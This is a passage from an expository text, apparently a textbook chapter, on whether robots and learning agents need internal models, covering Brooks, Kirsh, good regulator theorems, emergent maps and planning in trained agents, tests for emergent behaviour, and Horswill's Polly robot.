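The second robot follows a fixed map from its two sensors to its actions, and paint on the floor replaces the first robot's bit. If the wheels slip once at cell 1, the robot with the bit gets two readings of 0 in a row and stops in the wrong place, whereas the robot with the paint still detects the paint and tries again. Mopping the paint off the floor would make only the second robot fail.

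Neither solution is a map. The bit records only whether the robot has just left cell 0, so it would not help the robot stop at cell 3. The two-bit count from the earlier examples is more versatile, because a circuit can compare it with the number of any cell that a user names. Toto's links are more versatile still, because they let Toto choose between routes. The same-reading argument proves only that something, inside the machine or outside it, must differ between the two situations.

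Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, turned this argument into a theorem about agents that learn. They consider two versions of a world that share a state but require different actions there, and an agent that nobody tells which version it is in. Suppose that in each version the agent's score falls short of the best possible by at most ε, that it reaches the shared state with probability at least ρ, and that the right actions there are worth at least g more than the wrong ones. If we ignore the discounting of later rewards, the agent's memory at that state must differ between the two versions by at least

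1 − 2ε / (ρg),

where 0 means that the distributions of memory states are identical and 1 means that they do not overlap. With ε = 0.05, ρ = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the difference is at least 0.8.

Yamin and colleagues used a corridor that ends in a fork. The goal is at the end of the upper or the lower arm, and in one version of the world the controls for up and down are swapped. An agent without memory can succeed at most half the time by committing to an arm. The one they trained succeeded only 19% of the time, because it often failed to commit to an arm. An agent that received a window of its last three steps succeeded 88% of the time, and two agents with recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step, reached 75% and 78%. When the agents first arrived at the fork, a simple classifier could not determine the version of the world from any agent's internal state.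 After the agents with memory had entered an arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time.

Because of that delay, the experiment illustrates the argument well but hardly tests the theorem. The theorem compares the agent with an ideal agent tailored to each version. No agent can match that ideal when it first reaches the fork, because the corridor gives no clue about the controls.

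### Kirsh's case for concepts

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) asks whether 97% of human activity could run without concepts. Having a concept, in his sense, means being able to recognise a property that several things share and to consider whether other things might have it too. Someone with the concept "red" can think of an apple as red and wonder what a green door would look like painted red.

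He first concedes that the present situation can control an activity if a creature can pick up enough local cues from where it stands. In a jigsaw puzzle, his example, a player does not need to work out the overall shape of every piece, since a few corners and edges show whether a piece fits, and a player who is unsure can try it. The puzzle is hard perceptually but requires little reasoning, because one correct placement never spoils another and there are no dead ends.

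His next premise turns this into a condition. The present situation is enough only if it rules out actions with irreversibly bad effects later on. Otherwise the creature has to compare courses of action before it takes one. Kirsh then lists five kinds of activity that fail the condition:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, as when taking precautions
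- using information from a standpoint other than one's own, such as a recipe or a piece of advice
- solving problems, such as working out how many sheets of paper a parcel needs
- creative activities that no stimulus prompts, including much of language and music

Many everyday tasks require both responding to what is in view and using an internal model. Someone making tea can pour and stir by watching the cup, but has to know how many guests there are before setting out the cups.

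The argument depends most on the premise that these activities need concepts and not just some internal state. Kirsh grants that finite-state machines can encode information about the future, but he thinks this works only while the future depends on the present in a simple way. Once the possibilities branch, different possible futures call for different actions, and the creature has to weigh them. He gives similar arguments about failure and competing desires. When the standard fixes fail, a radio repairer reasons about how the set works, and the same fault can need different repairs in different sets. A machine with a ready response to every such case would need an enormous number of states.

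Without an internal model, a robot also has trouble applying what it learns to new objects. A robot that recognises a drink can by a red streak and a shiny circle has learned nothing that helps it pick up a coffee cup, whereas someone who can describe both as graspable containers has a reason to try the same grip. Backtracking is difficult too, because a place looks different on the way back. Animals can use scent and people can leave markers, but Kirsh argues that where neither is practical, a creature needs a record of the place that does not depend on the direction it was seen from.

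Brooks might answer that using concepts is too slow for most action. Kirsh replies that a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds, so at least one activity that clearly uses concepts is fast.

The list of activities is persuasive, and Herbert's can-collecting does not address most of it. The step from "the present is not enough" to "concepts are necessary" is weaker, because the one-bit robot responds to something its sensor no longer shows and has no concept of anything. The argument about numbers of states is better, but Kirsh notes an exception when a designer uses concepts and compiles the answer into the machine, which was the purpose of Rosenschein's compiler. For tasks specified in advance, the argument shows that the designer needs concepts. It applies to the machine itself when the tasks, advice or failures are unforeseen. Kirsh concludes that the 97%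 figure depends on how one counts abilities.

### Representation-hungry tasks and the replies

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio gave a more compact criterion in *Doing without Representing?* (1994). They thought that critics of representation had chosen examples, such as walking and steering, in which the relevant features are always available to the senses. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it involves things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, or if it requires sensitivity to something whose physical signs are too varied for any sensor to pick out. Planning next week's journey meets the first condition, and sorting valuable objects from worthless ones meets the second, because a stamp, a vase and a share certificate share no physical feature that makes them valuable.

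The first criterion is close to the same-reading argument, because when what matters is absent, the current reading is often the same whether or not it exists. The second criterion is about abstraction, and memory alone is not enough for it. A machine might see and remember every object and still have no way to group them. Neither criterion proves that the solution must be a symbol or a central model.

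Toto is the best answer from Brooks's own laboratory, since it deals with absent places without a central store. Iris van Rooij, Raoul Bongers and Pim Haselager challenged the criterion directly in *A Non-Representational Approach to Imagined Action* (2002). They studied how people judge whether they could reach a distant object with a rod. The action was only imagined, so the task should have been representation-hungry, but they modelled the judgements as the behaviour of a dynamical system that settles into "yes" or "no", with no component standing for the imagined reach. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that every task about possible action needs a stand-in. However, people could perceive the rod and the object, which makes the case much easier than planning a journey.

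Müller's own list of abilities that seem hard to achieve without central representational control includes memory, language, combining several senses, and thinking about what would happen if things were different. He also reports three complaints from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig: purely reactive robots fail when they have to integrate sensor data over time in a nontrivial way, their task is difficult to change, and they become hard to understand as their parts multiply. For these reasons, commercial robots usually used reactive control only in their lowest layer.

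Müller does not think the list settles the matter. Brooks believed that his approach allowed for prediction and the pursuit of goals, and Müller suspects that abilities such as perception seem to need a central model mainly because cognitive science has long described them that way. He sees no argument that gathering information, retaining it, assessing a situation and choosing between actions require central control. He thinks conscious experience does require it, but he admits that this is close to a tautology, and he knows of no proof that intelligent action requires consciousness. Müller is right that a machine can need information about absent things without needing one component to hold it all. But the textbook's complaints come from people who tried to build such machines, and the absence of an argument against them is weak evidence that anyone can.

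### Is every good regulator a model?

Several theorems appear to show that some tasks require an internal model. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the oldest in 1970, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator, such as a thermostat, acts to keep some outcome as steady as possible. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, which is zero when the outcome never varies. They proved that among the regulators that minimize this entropy, the simplest always take the same action in a given state of the system. They called this map from states to actions a model.

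Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem uses "model" in a much weaker sense than the word suggests. A fixed map from states to actions counts as a model, so a pure reflex like the memoryless ring robot's can qualify. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a regulator that takes the same action in every state would count. The theorem also doesn't cover good regulators that are, in Conant and Ashby's phrase, "unnecessarily complex", as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*.

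Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that does cover every good regulator, by changing what it means to have a model. An observer first chooses a set of good states, which are combinations of machine state and environment state that count as success. The machine is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of combinations, all of them good, that machine and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then attribute a belief to each machine state x:

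ψ(x) = {y : the pair (x, y) is in that set}.

When the machine is in state x, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that can occur with x. The theorem shows that these beliefs always change as a reasoner's should, given the machine's actions and readings, except that the machine may forget things.

Suppose the ring robot with the two-bit register and wheels that never slip succeeds when its register matches its cell. The set of successful pairs of register value and cell then contains four pairs, and the belief that goes with the value 2 is "the robot is at cell 2". Rosenschein's definition gives the same result, but uses correlation instead of success.

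Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the model an observer attributes to a regulator can be trivial. A doorstop regulates a door but has only one state, so the observer must attribute to it the single unchanging belief that the door is in one of the good positions. They contrast this with a detective's beliefs, which change with every clue. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model. In their view, the model belongs to the observer as much as to the machine, because the observer decides what counts as the agent and as success. The machine's dynamics must still support those choices. Because the theorem applies even to a doorstop, it cannot show that any task requires an internal map.

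### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues set out to prove something stronger, and they name Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model as the view at issue. They define a world model as an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability of each possible next state. They assume a world with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent's goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. They also assume that the agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

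Their proof extracts the probabilities by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that a ring robot which can see its cell sometimes slips, so that an attempt to step from cell 1 succeeds with probability 0.8, and that it can also wait. We give it this choice of goals:

1. Begin by stepping, and then succeed on at most k of the next 50 attempts to step from cell 1.
2. Begin by waiting, and then succeed on more than k of them.

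If k is 10, more than 10 successes are almost certain, so a competent agent begins by waiting. If k is 48, it begins by stepping. The changeover comes at about k = 40, and 40/50 gives the probability 0.8. We never look inside the robot, only at its first move for each value of k. Repeating this for every state and action yields a complete model, and if p is the true probability, the error of each estimate is at most

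√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal that consists of the first move and fifty attempts, each with its outcome, has depth n = 101. For an agent that always does as well as possible, the error is then at most about 0.06.

Richens and colleagues also prove, however, that if an agent is short-sighted, meaning optimal only for goals about the very next state, its choices may not be enough to infer any useful limits on the environment's transition probabilities. Such an agent picks whichever action is more likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 2% against 1% or 90% against 10%.

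One experiment used agents trained in random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The theorem shows that any agent meeting its conditions must have learned the statistics of its world. It applies less to Brooks's work than the paper's discussion suggests. Herbert and Genghis had a few built-in activities and accepted no list of goals, so the theorem does not cover them. Richens and colleagues also say that they prove only that the model is encoded in the policy, meaning the whole map from histories and goals to actions, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A huge table with one ready-made answer per goal would meet the theorem's conditions.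 Brooks could accept such a table as a machine without a central model, although he would not know how to build it.

In 2026, Cifuentes proved versions of the result for agents that choose partly at random and for worlds that the agent sees only in part, provided that δ is below one half. He also showed that much simpler goals suffice for agents that do not choose at random. He explains that the extension to partly hidden worlds is less surprising than it sounds, because after the first move the best policy for the test goals can act at random, and the agent may achieve a goal without detecting that it has. The agent needs only to judge which bet is better, not to know its own location, so the extension may have less bearing on the ring robot than it appears to. He adds that the result may fail if slow success counts for less, and that it does fail in general if the goals mention only what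 the agent can observe.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) rejects the assumption that an agent can be competent at every goal. It argues that such competence is generically unattainable if the world is far larger than the agent can master, so nobody should expect to recover a uniformly accurate model. It proposes testing the agent on a small set of goals and certifying only the transitions that those goals involve. This form of the theorem seems more useful for real agents, which tend to be good at some things and bad at others.

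### Maps and plans inside trained agents

These theorems concern what an outside observer could infer from behaviour. Two studies examined the internals of agents built without a module for mapping or planning, to find out whether training had produced one anyway.

Erik Wijmans, Manolis Savva and colleagues described the first in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023). They trained blind agents to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents received information about their own movement and the position of the goal, but none about walls or furniture. Each consisted of general-purpose network layers and a recurrent memory. The agents reached the goal about 95% of the time in houses that were new to them. They followed walls, took shortcuts and used roughly the last 1,000 steps of experience.

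The same-reading argument explains why such an agent needs memory, since a wall it bumped into a minute ago produces no reading now, but not why the memory should contain a map. Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the layout of the house from the agent's memory, and it recovered a rough plan of the places where the agent could move. They also gave one agent's final memory to a second agent, which had to make the same journey or return to the start. The second agent took more direct routes than the first. The memory therefore held spatial information that an agent could act on, though this does not prove that the first agent used all of it in the same way. The map tended to leave out detours that had led nowhere.

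Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so, unlike in Kirsh's jigsaw, one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The whole board is in view, so different situations always look different, and in principle a fixed map from boards to moves would be enough. The game is hard because such a map would be enormous unless the machine does some computation before it moves. The agent's network has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move.

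Bush and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict, from the network's activity at each square, the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a route for the agent and routes for the boxes, often before the first move. The routes improved as the network kept computing. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent replaced routes that proved unworkable. The agent also solved more puzzles when it had extra time before moving, an ability that appeared at about the same stage of training as the routes.

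To test whether the plan caused the agent's behavior, Bush and colleagues altered it. They set up boards with a short route and a longer one, then added activity to the network at selected squares so that the classifiers' output showed the longer route. The agent took the longer route in most cases, which is much better evidence of planning than the classifiers' output alone.

Richens and colleagues warn that tests of this kind can be circular. They argue that expecting an agent to adapt sensibly when someone alters its internal state is close to assuming that it has a causal model of its world. The warning applies to the conclusion that the agent understands Sokoban in general. Bush and colleagues can draw the more modest conclusion that particular patterns of activity stand for routes and steer the agent along them. The experiment could easily have refuted this conclusion.

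## How emergent behaviour relates to the specification

Emergent behaviour is a regularity in what a machine does that no part of its specification describes. For example, the designers of the Sokoban agent wrote no routes into its network, and the Didabots were not programmed to make heaps. People often use "emergent" loosely for anything striking, so the word needs a definition that lets us decide whether a particular machine's behaviour qualifies.

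### Wall-following and the test of surprise

In 1994 the robotics researcher Luc Steels discussed a robot that followed walls because two simpler behaviours ran at the same time, one avoiding obstacles and the other seeking out walls. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère quote his reason for calling the wall-following emergent in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*: the robot neither sensed "equidistance" to the wall nor used it in either behaviour. Steels, who worked on what he called emergent functionality, defined a behaviour as emergent if describing it requires new categories that are not needed to describe its components.

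Suppose a robot has one rule for seeking walls and another for avoiding them, and a sensor at its front measures the distance d, in centimetres, to a wall on its left. Seeking turns the robot towards the wall at a constant 10 degrees per second, and avoidance turns it away at 300/d degrees per second. At 20 cm the robot turns away at 15 − 10 = 5 degrees per second, and at 60 cm it turns towards the wall at the same rate. The two behaviours cancel at 30 cm, so the robot weaves for a while and then drives parallel to the wall at that distance. Neither rule specifies this distance, and no part of the robot compares the sensor reading with it.

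A robot that only avoids obstacles and otherwise goes forward will not follow a straight wall, because it turns away once and leaves. In a round room, however, the wall keeps curving into its path, so the same robot stays close to the wall and circles the room. Whether these two rules produce wall-following therefore depends on the shape of the room.

Ronald and colleagues proposed a stricter test with three conditions:

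1. **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language.
2. **Observation.** An observer who fully understands the design describes what the running system does, overall and over time, in a different language.
3. **Surprise.** The observer cannot readily see how the interactions cause the behaviour, and is therefore surprised.

They modelled the test on Alan Turing's test for intelligence, which also relies on a person's judgement instead of a formal definition. They applied it to four systems.

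| System | Language of design | Language of observation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wasps | Which brick to place, given the bricks nearby | The architecture of the nest | Emergent |
| Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid | On a white cell, paint it black and turn right; on a black cell, paint it white and turn left | A "highway", a repeating strip that extends indefinitely | Emergent |
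| Simulated birds | Keep apart, match the neighbours' heading, stay close | A flock that parts round an obstacle and reunites | Emergent in 1987, but no longer |
| Steels's robot | Avoid obstacles, seek walls | Following a wall | Not emergent |

The wall-following robot fails only the surprise criterion, because an observer who knows the two behaviours can easily deduce the third. For example, anyone who sees that the distance above is 300/10, or 30 cm, can predict that doubling the strength of seeking will reduce it to 15 cm.

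### Does emergence disappear with understanding?

A behaviour can stop being emergent under the test of Ronald and colleagues, who judge emergence by how quickly the observer's surprise wears off. They withdrew the label from the simulated birds because the technique had become common in computer graphics, and they accept that the verdict depends on how sophisticated the observer is. By Steels's definition, wall-following remains emergent however well anyone understands it, because neither of its two rules includes "parallel to the wall".

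Steels's definition gives a stable answer but classes a great deal of behaviour as emergent, including the ring robot's passing the chute every four ticks. The test of surprise is more selective, but two people who agree about everything a robot does can still disagree about whether its behaviour is emergent.

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, offer a more useful criterion in passing. They apply the emergence label to neural networks that classify patterns, such as handwritten letters, because an observer who knows every connection still cannot fully explain the network's response to a new pattern, or predict it "without exact computation". Whether a system's behaviour can be predicted without running it depends on the system and the available mathematics. A person can stop being surprised by Langton's ant after seeing the highway twice and still have no quicker way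 than running it to find out what the ant will do from a new starting pattern.

Ronald and Sipper also apply the label to robots whose controllers come from an evolutionary algorithm. This use of the word is loose, because the designer usually states the algorithm's measure of success in the language of observation, for instance as the number of objects collected. Collecting objects is then part of the specification, so it is not emergent in our sense, although the designer has not specified how the robot does it.

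### Deriving behaviour or discovering it

Ronald and Sipper quote the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who asked why nobody could exactly predict robots' behaviour even though ordinary algorithms coordinate their parts. Part of the answer is that the system includes the environment as well as the algorithm, and the designer may not have described the environment.

Rosenschein's method requires that description. Behaviour follows from the circuit and the background constraints, so a regularity that nobody wrote down may still be provable. For example, the ring robot's specification does not mention recovery from slips, because it assumes that the wheels never slip. But anyone who replaces that assumption with a constraint that allows occasional slips can prove that the circuit with the reset recovers.

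In Brooks's laboratory, the builders found out what their robots did by running them. Brooks says a robot's intelligence comes partly from its situation, from how its sensors transform signals and from its physical coupling with the world. He adds that it is sometimes hard to identify one event or place in the system as the reason for an action. This was hard with Herbert, whose arm began its search because its wheels had stopped. The stopped wheels still explain the search, but such an explanation has to include the world as well as the program, and the builders had written down only the program.

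The two approaches can be combined. A designer can build a robot by trial and error and then work out which facts about its surroundings it relies on. Rosenschein and Kaelbling tried this kind of analysis on several existing vision algorithms that match the features of a model to those of an image. They understood the algorithms' logical basis better afterwards, but did not immediately see from the analysis how to extend them to less constrained surroundings. A student in Brooks's laboratory had more success with a whole robot.

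### Polly and the carpet

Ian Horswill built Polly, a robot that gave simple tours of the seventh floor of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*, he explains the robot by starting from a more general machine and simplifying it one step at a time. For each step, he names the property that the surroundings must have for the simplification to be valid.

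He calls the set of environments in which a machine works its habitat. Two mechanisms are conditionally equivalent given a constraint C if they behave alike in every environment that satisfies C. Suppose that a chain of such steps, with constraints C₁ to Cₙ, leads from a general mechanism g to a specialised one s. If H stands for habitat, then

H_s ⊇ H_g ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ.

The specialised mechanism works wherever the general one works and all the constraints hold. It may also work where the general one fails.

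Polly's first problem was to steer towards the side with more free floor. A general solution uses two cameras. It matches features between the two images, uses each feature's shift to calculate its distance, and marks the positions of objects on a floor plan. This takes a lot of computation, and it has trouble on plain carpet, which has no features to match. The system can assume that a plain surface is flat, but it would then miss a sudden drop in a floor of the same plain material. The supposedly general system therefore also depends on a fact about offices, that their floors are flat.

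Horswill simplifies it in three steps:

- The robot only has to compare the two sides, so it doesn't need distances in metres. Any quantity that always increases with distance will do.
- If all obstacles rest on a flat floor, height in the image is such a quantity. For a level camera half a metre above the floor, with a focal length of 60 pixels, the foot of an object Z metres away appears 30/Z pixels below the horizon. A cabinet at 1.5 metres meets the floor 20 pixels below the horizon, and a chair at 3 metres meets it 10 pixels below.
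- If the floor has no visible texture and the obstacles do, a texture detector can find the obstacles.

The resulting program starts at the bottom of each column of the image and moves up until it reaches a textured pixel. The height it reaches measures the free floor in that direction, and the robot turns towards the side where the columns are tallest.

The second and third steps depend on the habitat. The second, which Horswill calls the ground-plane constraint, also excludes objects that overhang their base, such as a pyramid balanced on its point. The third, the background-texture constraint, allows a patterned carpet if the pattern is fine enough. Patterns look finer from farther away, so a filter that responds only to coarse patterns will not respond to the carpet beyond a certain distance. The constraint also requires even lighting.

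Horswill treats Polly's route-finding the same way. He starts from a planner that searches all the robot's possible positions and orientations for a safe path, and derives a rule that compares two pairs of coordinates.

| Property of the habitat | Simplification |
|---|---|
| Objects rest on a flat floor | Use height in the image for distance |
| The floor is plain and the objects are not | Detect texture to find obstacles |
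| Corridors connect all the places that matter | Choose between corridors instead of planning exact paths |
| The corridors form a grid | At each intersection, turn in a direction that brings the goal closer |
| The robot soon faces the way it is going | Use its orientation as the record of its current action |

The last step removes the register that records which way Polly is going. Polly needs this information between intersections, but its heading already provides it, since a robot going north is facing north. Horswill remarks that Polly stores its state in its motor, much as the paint in our earlier example stored a bit on the floor.

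The derivation also accounts for behaviour that looks like a change of mind. If Polly misses a landmark, it drives on to the next one, compares coordinates, finds that the goal is now behind it and turns back. Polly has no plan to revise, and its rule for intersections does not mention mistakes or going back, but one can deduce from the rule that the robot will return.

### What Polly did and where it failed

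*Polly* (Horswill, 1993) describes a robot that drove around corridors looking for visitors. When someone approached, it introduced itself, offered a tour and asked the person to wave a foot to accept, since its camera could see only legs and feet. It then led the visitor round and described places as it came to them. The program had fewer than a thousand lines, not counting device drivers and data structures, and processed fifteen 64-by-48-pixel images a second on a cheap onboard processor.

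The part of Polly that avoided obstacles and followed corridors ran for hundreds of hours. It worked on the third to eighth floors of the building but not on the ninth, where Polly braked for reflections of the ceiling lights in the shiny floor. Polly also braked for strong shadows and treated the boundaries between differently coloured carpets as obstacles. Horswill fixed the carpet problem by adding a routine that detected these boundaries and made the edge detector ignore horizontal lines. In a trial at Brown University, some areas were too dark for the camera, and in others the edge between floor and wall was too faint to detect.

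Polly was weakest at recognising places. In ten trials each way, it recognised the kitchen eight times going west and ten times going east. Going west, it failed completely after someone moved the water bottles in the kitchen doorway, because it compared the view with a stored picture that included them. People standing in the way also hid landmarks. When Polly kept track of its position, it navigated almost flawlessly, and it often drove laps for over an hour. But if it was at the western edge of the building and its program placed it east of its goal, one routine kept turning it west while another, designed to free it when it was stuck, kept turning it back.

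Most of these failures occur when the environment violates a constraint assumed in the derivation. Reflections and carpet boundaries make the floor look textured, shadows make the lighting uneven, and a wall with a faint edge does not stand out from the floor. A designer who knows which constraint was violated can work out what to change. In a building with a patterned carpet of a distinctive colour, the designer could replace the texture detector with a colour detector and keep the measurement of column heights, since only the detector relied on the carpet being plain.

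Horswill claims that such an analysis can predict how a robot will perform in new surroundings, but the evidence from Polly supports a more modest claim. He used the method mainly after the robot was working, because his first guess at an algorithm was rarely good enough and deriving one from false constraints wastes effort. The analysis explains the failure on the ninth floor well, but he does not say that he predicted it. *Specialization of Perceptual Processes* (Horswill, 1994) reports that Polly's gears and circuit boards had worn out, but that other robots in the laboratory were using Polly's navigation algorithms and a commercial version of its collision avoidance was available.

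The same program gave tours on the seventh floor but stopped for reflections on the ninth. It contained no statement about shiny floors, or even flat ones, so someone checking only the code would have found nothing wrong. Whether the program meets a specification such as "drive down the corridor and stop only for obstacles" depends on which corridors the specification covers. The same is true of Rosenschein's circuits, but their designer has to state the constraints on the environment before the compiler can produce anything.

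### Clancey's four places for knowledge

If a robot's competence depends on facts that its program does not contain, it is unclear where its knowledge is. Clancey distinguished four answers and found each in the work of a particular group.

In classical planning, the robot's knowledge is in its memory, which stores descriptions of the world and of what the robot should do. For Rosenschein, the knowledge is in the designer's specification rather than in the robot. For Agre, knowledge is the capacity to maintain a relation with things while acting on them, as Pengi does with the bee it is attacking. A fourth view is that an observer attributes the knowledge. Clancey's example of this is AARON, Harold Cohen's drawing program.

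Cohen faced a problem that Shakey's builders did not. He wanted AARON to produce new drawings, so he could not give it a representation of drawings that did not exist yet. Any description of the world that he built in would also limit what AARON could draw. He therefore made the program work by feedback. AARON generates each line by comparing the current state of the drawing with a desired state, without ever planning the line completely in advance. It places things according to the space that its earlier decisions have left.

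By Steels's definition, the depth that viewers see in the pictures is emergent if AARON's rules contain no category of depth. Clancey's own example suggests that they may contain one. He illustrates the program's internal terms with a figure that "is occluded by the object to its left", and occlusion normally means that one thing is in front of another. A programmer could produce occlusion with a purely two-dimensional rule, such as not drawing inside an existing outline. But Cohen would have chosen that rule because he knew how overlapping objects look, so his knowledge of depth would still have entered the program through it.

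Clancey's main argument was that Rosenschein's move from stored knowledge to a specified relation, though a significant advance, did not go far enough. Each of these programs embodies its designer's ontology, meaning the kinds of object, event and property that the designer takes the world to contain. Compiling the specification into a circuit makes the machine faster but keeps that ontology, because the circuit corresponds to the formulas it came from. The formulas are expressions in a language rather than a neutral record of the world, and the designer may come to read them differently, just as someone who writes a conventional knowledge base may come to reinterpret it. Clancey concluded that what the notation means "cannot be objectively specified", and that Rosenschein was wrong to write as if his constraints simply described physical reality.

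Clancey extended the criticism to Agre. A term such as *the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking* makes its point of view explicit, but Agre still wrote it into the program. Clancey thought one could argue that Agre's programs do not differ fundamentally from conventional ones, and that the hyphens only show how to read names that programs had always used.

### Can a constraint be wrong whatever its wording?

The history of Polly gives Clancey some support. A designer who writes "the floor has no texture" is probably thinking of carpet. After the ninth floor, the same designer will read the sentence as excluding reflections as well. The designer's experience of the robot has changed the meaning of the sentence without changing its wording.

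Horswill gives the best reply in his conclusion, where he calls the constraints that designers build into their machines "partial theories of the environment" and says that theories must be tested. To test the constraint on texture, someone can carry the camera along an empty corridor and record whether the detector responds. On the ninth floor, it responds to reflections in the shiny floor. The designer chose to care about texture and chose the word for it, but neither choice affects this response.

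Clancey's view of proof also needs qualifying. A valid proof guarantees its conclusion under any reading of the terms that makes the premises true. If someone reads "the robot is at cell 2" as a statement about the number of ticks, the premises and the conclusion change together, so the theorem is about something else but the proof is still valid. Tests like the one in the corridor are needed to find out whether the premises are true under a given reading.

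Part of Clancey's argument survives this reply. The person carrying the camera has to judge that the corridor is empty, and people may disagree about whether a doormat or a sheet of paper is an obstacle. Horswill counts braking for a shadow as a mistake because he wanted a robot that drives over shadows. What counts as an obstacle, and therefore as a failure, depends on the robot's purpose, which cannot be found by measuring the floor. But a specification can still be tested under Clancey's view, since he wrote that it is valid if the designer's goals, the machine's behaviour and the designer's observations fit together, and the behaviour may not fit.

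### Removing the designer's commitments

Clancey ended by asking how far the designer's commitments can be removed from the structures built into a machine. One step would be to restrict the built-in categories to what the sensors register, or to simple perceptual structures that form during the machine's early interactions with its surroundings. He also considered a more radical hypothesis, that all perceiving is a form of learning. By that standard, Pengi and Rosenschein's machines react to their sensors but never perceive, because they never distinguish a kind of thing that their designers had not already distinguished. A term such as "potentially-attacking-bee" would count as perception only if it were a new way of seeing for the robot itself. Clancey suggested improvised jazz, dance and drawing as better models than executing a fixed program, and hoped that neural networks might provide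 a memory that embodies recurrent interactions without describing them.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling were moving towards learning for practical reasons. Their 1990 report describes an ideal in which the compiled robot fills in details and corrects errors in its specification by learning from experience. Kaelbling demonstrated trial-and-error learning on a small mobile robot. The designer of such a system does not have to get every constraint right at the start, but still chooses the sensors, the possible actions and the signal that counts as success. Similarly, the Sokoban agent developed its own internal patterns for routes, but its designers decided what it would see and what would earn a reward.

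Removing commitments from the mechanism also removes the list of constraints that explained Polly's failures. Ronald and Sipper illustrate this with two imaginary projects for the same office. In one, an engineer paints lines on the floor for a mail cart to follow and can predict its route from the layout. In the other, the engineer uses an evolutionary algorithm to produce a robot that picks up rubbish. It collects 72% of the items in tests, but the engineer cannot fully explain how. If the client moves to a new building, the engineer can only run the evolution again on site, whereas Horswill could have named the part of Polly that depended on the carpet. For this reason, Ronald and Sipper argue that only extremely rigorous testing can justify confidence in an evolved machine.

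## What can be read from a machine's design

Horswill could say which part of Polly relied on plain carpet because he had worked out what the robot assumed about its building. Someone who has only a circuit diagram, or only the weights of a neural network, knows less than that. The definitions of information content, specification and emergent behaviour lead to four predictions about what such a person can conclude. All four are inferences from the definitions rather than experimental results:

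- **A diagram without its environment does not fix what the states convey.** Information content is whatever must be true of the world when a state occurs, and the diagram leaves out the world.
- **Finding no symbols does not show that information is absent.** Any value that varies systematically with a fact can carry it.
- **A word that fits the behaviour need not name a part.** Behaviour comes from the machine and its surroundings together, so a regularity in it may have no counterpart in the mechanism.
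- **A reading taken from the specification can fail when a background constraint fails.** The proof that a state has its intended meaning assumes the constraints.

### One register on four rings

The ring robot's two-bit register counts from 0 to 3 and then returns to 0, one step per tick, except that a sensor reading of 1 at cell 0 sets it to 1. Suppose the same robot runs on a ring of five cells. It starts at cell 0 with 0 in the register, and its wheels never slip.

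| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sensor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Register | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At cell 4 the register holds 0 and the sensor reads 0, so the register moves on to 1 as the robot arrives at cell 0. The reading there sets it to 1 again for cell 1. After the start, the value 0 therefore goes with cell 4, and the value 1 goes with both cell 0 and cell 1. Other rings give other meanings:

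| Register | 3 cells | 4 cells | 5 cells | 6 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never occurs | cell 0 | cell 4 | cell 4 |
| 1 | cell 1 | cell 1 | cell 0 or 1 | cell 1 or 5 |
| 2 | cell 2 | cell 2 | cell 2 | cell 0 or 2 |
| 3 | cell 0 | cell 3 | cell 3 | cell 3 |

The circuit is identical in all four columns. On four cells, the register never holds 0 while the sensor reads 0, so the designer was free to choose the register's next value in that case. A circuit that kept the register at 0 would behave identically on four cells, but on five cells its value 0 would correspond to cells 4 and 0, and its value 1 to cell 1 alone.

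Watching the robot work may not reveal the change. If it drops a parcel whenever the register holds 2, and the chute is at cell 2, every parcel lands in the chute when the ring has three, four or five cells, but half of them land at cell 0 when it has six.

Fagin and colleagues define a system as the set of all the ways it could run, environment included, so the robot on four cells and the robot on five are different systems. The 1989 paper in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's report likewise says that analysing an existing machine starts from two descriptions, one of the machine and one of its environment. The diagram still determines the register's response to any sequence of readings, and it shows that a register with only four values can never distinguish five cells.

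### A microprocessor studied like a brain

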